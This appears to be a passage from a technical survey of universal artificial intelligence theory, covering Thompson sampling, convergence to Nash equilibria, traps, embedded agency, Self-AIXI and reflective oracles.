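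Milder priors can also end exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards. The prior assigns probability ½ to the risky action never giving a reward of 1. At the start, trying it once is worth at least 0.5875, more than the safe action's ½. But after a failure at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward of 1 is 1/103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent never tries again, even if the risky action starts to give a reward of 1 at step 1,000.

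No choice of prior removes the problem completely. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports Laurent Orseau's proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior learns to act optimally in all computable stochastic environments, even on average over time.

### Thompson sampling

The convergence result therefore uses strategies that are asymptotically optimal in mean. For a strategy π, V^π(h) is the value of π in the true environment after history h, and V*(h) is the highest value any strategy can achieve there after h. π is asymptotically optimal in mean if, in every environment in the class, the expectation of V*(h) − V^π(h) tends to 0 as the history grows.

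Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that Thompson sampling has this property if the player follows an optimal strategy for each drawn environment for H steps before drawing again. H is the effective horizon, the number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, H is the smallest k for which 0.9ᵏ ≤ ε, so H = 22 when ε = 0.1. As ε shrinks towards 0 during the procedure, the player follows each strategy for longer. The player needs to keep to one strategy for many steps because some plans yield reward only after that long.

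In Cohen and colleagues' example, a Thompson sampler that fails at step 100 will eventually try the risky action again, because each much later draw still has a nearly 1 per cent chance of picking an environment in which that action already yields a reward.

The proof has to show that the drawn environment's optimal strategy is also good in the true environment. The probability of the true environment almost surely does not fall to 0, and Bayesian forecasts become accurate for whatever the player does. Any environment that keeps substantial probability must therefore agree with the true one about the results of the player's own behaviour. That behaviour includes the optimal strategy for each plausible environment, because the player sometimes draws that environment. If each plausible environment has a probability of at least 0.1, the player draws a given one twice in a row with a probability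 of at least 0.01, and two draws are enough to cover a full horizon from any point between them. So if two environments' predictions for the Thompson sampler differ by at most 0.0001, their predictions for each of these optimal strategies differ by at most 0.01.

Suppose the value of each environment's optimal strategy differs by at most 0.01 between the drawn environment ρ and the true environment μ. The μ-optimal strategy is then worth at most 0.01 more in μ than in ρ. In ρ, the ρ-optimal strategy is at least as good, and it is worth at most 0.01 less in μ. The player, who follows the ρ-optimal strategy, is therefore within 0.02 of the optimum in μ.

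### From one learner to an equilibrium

The single-agent theorem applies to every player because each player's subjective environment is in the class. For example, if a player's expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability that the shortfall is 0.05 or more is at most 2 per cent. With three such players, the probability that all of them play 0.05-best responses is at least 94 per cent. As the shortfalls vanish, the probability of an ε-Nash equilibrium tends to 1 for every ε > 0.

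For this argument to work, Thompson sampling over the class must be a strategy in the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is if the discounting and the prior weights are estimable and the weights sum to 1, as they do when the k-th program has weight 2⁻ᵏ. In 2016, Leike and colleagues called a shortfall in the weights unimportant for the Bayesian mixture, but it matters for Thompson sampling. If the weights summed to only 0.9, one draw in ten could fail at the start, leaving the player without a strategy. The oracle completed ζ in a similar situation, but completing a mixture doesn't provide the separate weights that Thompson sampling needs, and if the oracle completed each weight separately, they might not sum to 1.

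With a limit-computable oracle, one can fix limit-computable strategies in advance, without knowing the game, that converge in every computable game. Fully computable strategies probably can't do this, since Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal, in closely related senses, across all deterministic computable environments.

The result is stronger than the one for known games in one respect, because the strategies themselves become ε-best responses. If the two players who defect forever were Thompson samplers, they would eventually draw the cooperative hypothesis and test it. But the equilibrium still isn't subgame perfect, because players don't learn what follows from histories they never reach.

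The convergence is weaker, since a mistake is improbable at any late time but mistakes may never stop. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which a Thompson sampler keeps testing a detour that might have become profitable. With a discount factor of 0.9, its strategy falls at least 0.045 short of the optimum infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq, whose shortfall almost surely tends to 0 in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded. A version of Inq inside the oracle-based class would give almost sure convergence to equilibrium as well.

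### No rates, no selection and no protection from traps

None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes of environments. The theorems also do not select an equilibrium, so they are compatible with permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

A more serious limitation is that optimality is measured from the current history. Suppose a game has a button that sets everyone's rewards to 0 forever. Once somebody has pressed it, all strategies are worth 0, so every strategy is a best response and the players are in equilibrium. A Thompson sampler will press the button if it remains available, because it will eventually sample a computable environment in which the button leads to perfect rewards. No observation can count against such environments until someone presses the button.

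Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for single agents. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-perfect rewards forever. Then, for any given event, an agent whose shortfall almost surely tends to 0 in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose average shortfall tends to 0. They count Thompson sampling among these, although the 2016 paper left open whether it qualifies. They think a Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring may be behaving reasonably.

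One response is to assume that mistakes can be repaired. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show that if the loss from switching late to the optimal strategy tends to 0, so does the average reward lost per step. With a constant discount factor, however, this condition requires recovery to become ever faster.

Later work lets the agent ask for help. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to 0. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) goes further in a more restricted setting by making the total probability of a catastrophe, not just the average per step, tend to 0. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for Markov decision processes (environments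 whose next state depends only on the current state and action) with irreversible changes. Its total loss and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

These results concern a single learner, and Mentee's guarantee would not ensure convergence to equilibrium among several. A player who does as well as a mentor may still be far from a best response, so several such players could avoid the button but never reach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

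## Agents that are part of the world they predict

An embedded agent is part of the world it predicts. Other parts of that world may model the agent, copy it or damage it, so it needs hypotheses that include itself. The standard theory of universal agents doesn't allow for such hypotheses. Its central model, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, maximises expected reward under a prior that covers all computable environments and favours simple ones. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player.

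### Why AIXI cannot predict a copy of itself

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI is harder to compute than any of these environments because it has to find the best response to a mixture of them all. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

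An obvious repair is to treat actions like percepts and let the agent predict the whole sequence of both, using a universal mixture that favours simple hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and test it on a trivial environment, where each percept repeats the action just taken. AIXI's mixture includes this environment, so it gives the correct percepts at least a fixed positive probability, however long the run. Under joint AIXI's mixture, some sequence of actions makes this probability fall to 0. Its predictions remain uncertain infinitely often, although every earlier percept matched the action.

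The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. Rescaling the forecasts to sum to 1 is enough for learning deterministic environments, but it is not known whether it is enough for stochastic ones.

A reflective oracle removes the mismatch more directly. Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor constructed in 2015, uses the reflective class of environments. Its actions are no harder to compute than its hypotheses, and an environment in the class can contain a copy of the agent. If the oracle is limit-computable, the agent is too, whereas no one has shown that exactly optimal AIXI is limit-computable.

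### Choosing by predicting one's own later actions

Reflective AIXI still plans. It works out the best action for every future situation and assumes that it will take it. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour instead. Self-AIXI has a mixture ξ over environments and a mixture ζ over strategies that it might itself be following, and it updates ζ on its own past actions. After history h, it chooses

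π_S(h) ∈ argmax over a of V(ζ, ξ | h, a),

where V(ζ, ξ | h, a) is the expected discounted reward in ξ of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. AIXI would put the best possible strategy in place of ζ.

Self-AIXI optimises only the next action. Each choice is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and ζ learns from that choice, so the next choice can improve on ζ's prediction again. The idea comes from systems such as MuZero, which train a model to imitate the results of their own search. In experiments with small approximations, Self-AIXI did better than a planning agent in three environments and equally well in two.

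For ζ to learn the agent's behaviour, ζ's class of strategies must include π_S. Catt and colleagues note that one can add a mixture of environments to its own class and rescale the weights. They suggest doing the same for strategies and leave the details to later work. But adding π_S to the class changes ζ, which may in turn change π_S. This is the grain of truth problem again, with the agent's future self as the opponent.

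Wyeth and colleagues fill the gap with two theorems. In the first, ζ is the dominant mixture over the oracle-based strategies, and the environments can be any class with a dominant mixture ξ that a program can estimate without an oracle. The tie-breaking query then keeps π_S in the class, as it does for other best responses. The first theorem doesn't cover the class of all computable environments, because no program can list its members. The second theorem uses a typed oracle for both strategies and environments, which provides dominant mixtures for both reflective classes. Self-AIXI can then be uncertain about the game, the other players and itself, and still belong to its own class.

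They also correct an equation in the 2023 paper that fails to update ζ on the action under consideration. Suppose a player is deciding whether to give in to a temptation. Under the corrected definition, giving in today is evidence that the player will give in tomorrow, and the value of giving in reflects this. The correction makes Self-AIXI an evidential decision-maker, which treats its choice as evidence even about things the choice doesn't cause, whereas a causal decision-maker considers only the choice's effects.

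### Trusting one's future self

Belonging to the class makes the agent's self-predictions accurate along the path it follows, but not necessarily on paths it avoids. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 0.5, crossing 1 and drowning 0, AIXI plans to jump and then swim, while Self-AIXI jumps only if ζ gives swimming a probability above 0.5. At 0.4, it stays on the island and never discovers that it would have swum.

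Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption when they prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. They assume that the largest expected shortfall from the optimum after any next action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own next action, for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the largest shortfall can be at most about 11 per cent larger than the agent's own. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition, called "reasonable off-policy", essentially assumes the conclusion. The two theorems don't address it, and when they appeared nobody had verified it for any combination of strategies and environments. The theorems therefore show that a consistent Self-AIXI exists, but not that it ends up acting as well as AIXI.

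Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the condition by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a uniformly random action with probability τ in each round. With two actions and τ = 0.01, it has at least a 1 in 8 million chance of following any given plan for the next three rounds, so it will eventually test any mistaken belief about the plan. If the agent belongs to its own class, its shortfall almost surely ends up small. The random actions cause a permanent loss of reward, which the proof bounds by 2τ/(1 − γ), or 0.02 when τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9. The agent on the island will eventually jump and find that it swims, with a small risk that a random action makes it sink. Random actions will also eventually lead it to press any button that sets all rewards to 0.

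The same technique improves the result for several players, where Thompson samplers may never stop making occasional mistakes. Kim and Lee define another agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. If all players are AIQI agents with a grain of truth, then almost surely each of them eventually plays an ε-best response in every round, for an ε fixed in advance.

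### One belief about actions and percepts

Wyeth's July 2025 proposal replaces Self-AIXI's two mixtures with a single mixture over complete histories of actions and percepts. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it. This agent is joint AIXI with a reflective oracle, except that it looks only one action ahead.

An agent that predicts its own actions doesn't have to assume that it will control them later. For example, a robot might clean up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there, and stay out if the expected damage is too high.

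Using one mixture instead of two matters less than one might expect because, with a reflective oracle, each form of belief gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent that starts with separate models of its actions and its environment can therefore learn from experience to treat them as linked, and an agent that starts with a joint model can learn to treat them as separate.

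Wyeth also tried to replace the off-policy condition with self-trust. The proposed theorem states that an agent in a deterministic environment is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing in the same way. Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth thinks a special oracle might repair the proof but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

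### Cooperating with a twin

Evidential reasoning matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting earns ¼ more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. In a single round, a player who considers the opponent's move independent of its own therefore defects, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates if the player cooperates, and q the probability that the twin cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating is worth ¾p and defecting is worth ¼ + ¾q, so an evidential player cooperates if p − q > ⅓. A player who is certain that the twin will make the same move has p = 1 and q = 0, and expects ¾ from cooperating and ¼ from defecting.

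Meulemans and colleagues show how such correlations can arise from a prior that favours simplicity. Their agents have beliefs about universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour as well as its environment. A universe that runs one program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and the instruction to run it again takes 10. A universe that runs the agent's program twice then has 2⁹⁹⁰ times the prior weight of one that runs it alongside any particular unrelated program of 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior of this kind always makes the agent's strategy informative about its environment, though the correlation may be too weak for cooperation.

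In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. Agents with a grain of truth converge to an ε-version of this equilibrium. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents also take into account the true similarities between them, requires further conditions.

The difference matters because twins who always cooperate never see what happens when one defects, so they can predict each other perfectly and still be wrong about q. For the same reason, the form of the prior can affect behaviour even though Wyeth's two forms of belief differ by at most a constant factor. Experience corrects the difference between these beliefs only for actions the agent takes.

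Independent random exploration would test the correlation. If a twin occasionally defected at random, it would see the other cooperate in the same round and learn that its random moves carry no information about the other's. Agents like Kim and Lee's therefore approach a Nash equilibrium. In a repeated game they may still cooperate, but only if defecting would have bad enough consequences later.

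Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth by proving that a Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This is a universal predictor that stays consistent even if the universe contains agents who use it to make their own predictions. They offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles, which are also self-referential, since an oracle answers questions about any program that uses that same oracle. The inductor is the more direct tool for agents that act on forecasts, because it is already a predictor, whereas one has to build a predictor from an oracle's answers. But those answers have other uses, such as completing programs that never halt.

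### Players with different oracles

The main objection to the theory comes from Wyeth and colleagues themselves, who find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and each uses an oracle to find the best reply to the other's program. They both drive on the left if they share one reflective oracle, and on the right if they share another. If each driver uses a different one of these oracles, they choose different sides and earn 0. This can happen because each oracle is guaranteed to be right only about programs that use it.

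Drivers who meet repeatedly could learn from their collisions, provided each one's strategy is in the other's class. Every computable strategy is in the class for every oracle, so a player can learn to predict any computable opponent without sharing an oracle. The difficulty arises with opponents who are themselves oracle-based Bayesians, which is the case the construction is meant to handle. In an extreme case, one player's oracle allows a deterministic sequence of moves that is not limit-computable. Any single infinite sequence with positive probability under limit-computable beliefs is itself limit-computable, so an opponent with a limit-computable oracle must give this sequence probability zero, and absolute continuity fails.

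The paper's most convincing partial defence concerns self-prediction. A single agent can sensibly use one oracle to model both itself and its environment, and the environment need not use an oracle at all, as long as it belongs to the class. This defence covers every computable environment, but not an environment that contains another Self-AIXI with a different oracle.

More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or subagents within one mind, might share an oracle. A culture can settle which side of the road to drive on, but an oracle settles infinitely many such questions, including ones no culture has faced. The suggestion fits subagents better, because a designer could give them all the same algorithm for approximating a limit-computable oracle, and they would have the same answers after the same number of steps. But a subagent that ran the algorithm for longer might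 have backtracked to a different branch, and no general test would show whether the others would eventually follow.

Even players who share an oracle have unlimited time to compute. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of reflective AIXI and say it makes it unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Wyeth points out that such an agent would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. These agents are embedded in the sense that they appear in their own hypotheses, but they couldn't run on a computer inside the worlds those hypotheses describe.

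### Learning rules for part of the world

An agent smaller than its world can't model everything in it, so it needs to learn rules that hold for some observations even if it can't explain the rest. In the copying environment where joint AIXI failed, one such rule is that each percept repeats the action, however the actions are generated. Kusum proved that the reflective predictor learns every computable rule of this kind, whatever process generates the other bits, so the adversarial actions no longer prevent learning.

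The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this hybrid belongs to the predictor's hypothesis class, so the predictor dominates it and can't do much worse in total. Since the two differ only where the rule applies, the predictor must learn the rule. The ordinary universal mixture isn't guaranteed to learn it, because a hybrid built from the mixture's forecasts may lie outside its class.

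A rule can also give a range of probabilities. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies uses a different oracle, and the only regularity in its play is that it chooses heads with probability at least 0.6 after each round it loses. Knowing this is enough for a player who wins by matching to do well in those rounds. If the rule and the fixed overhead in Kusum's theorem together take 100 bits, the expected number of rounds in which the player's forecast falls more than 0.1 below that range is at most about 3,470. In all other rounds that follow an opponent's loss, the player gives heads a probability of at least 0.5. Partial rules therefore offer some protection against opponents outside the class, though less than a grain of truth would.
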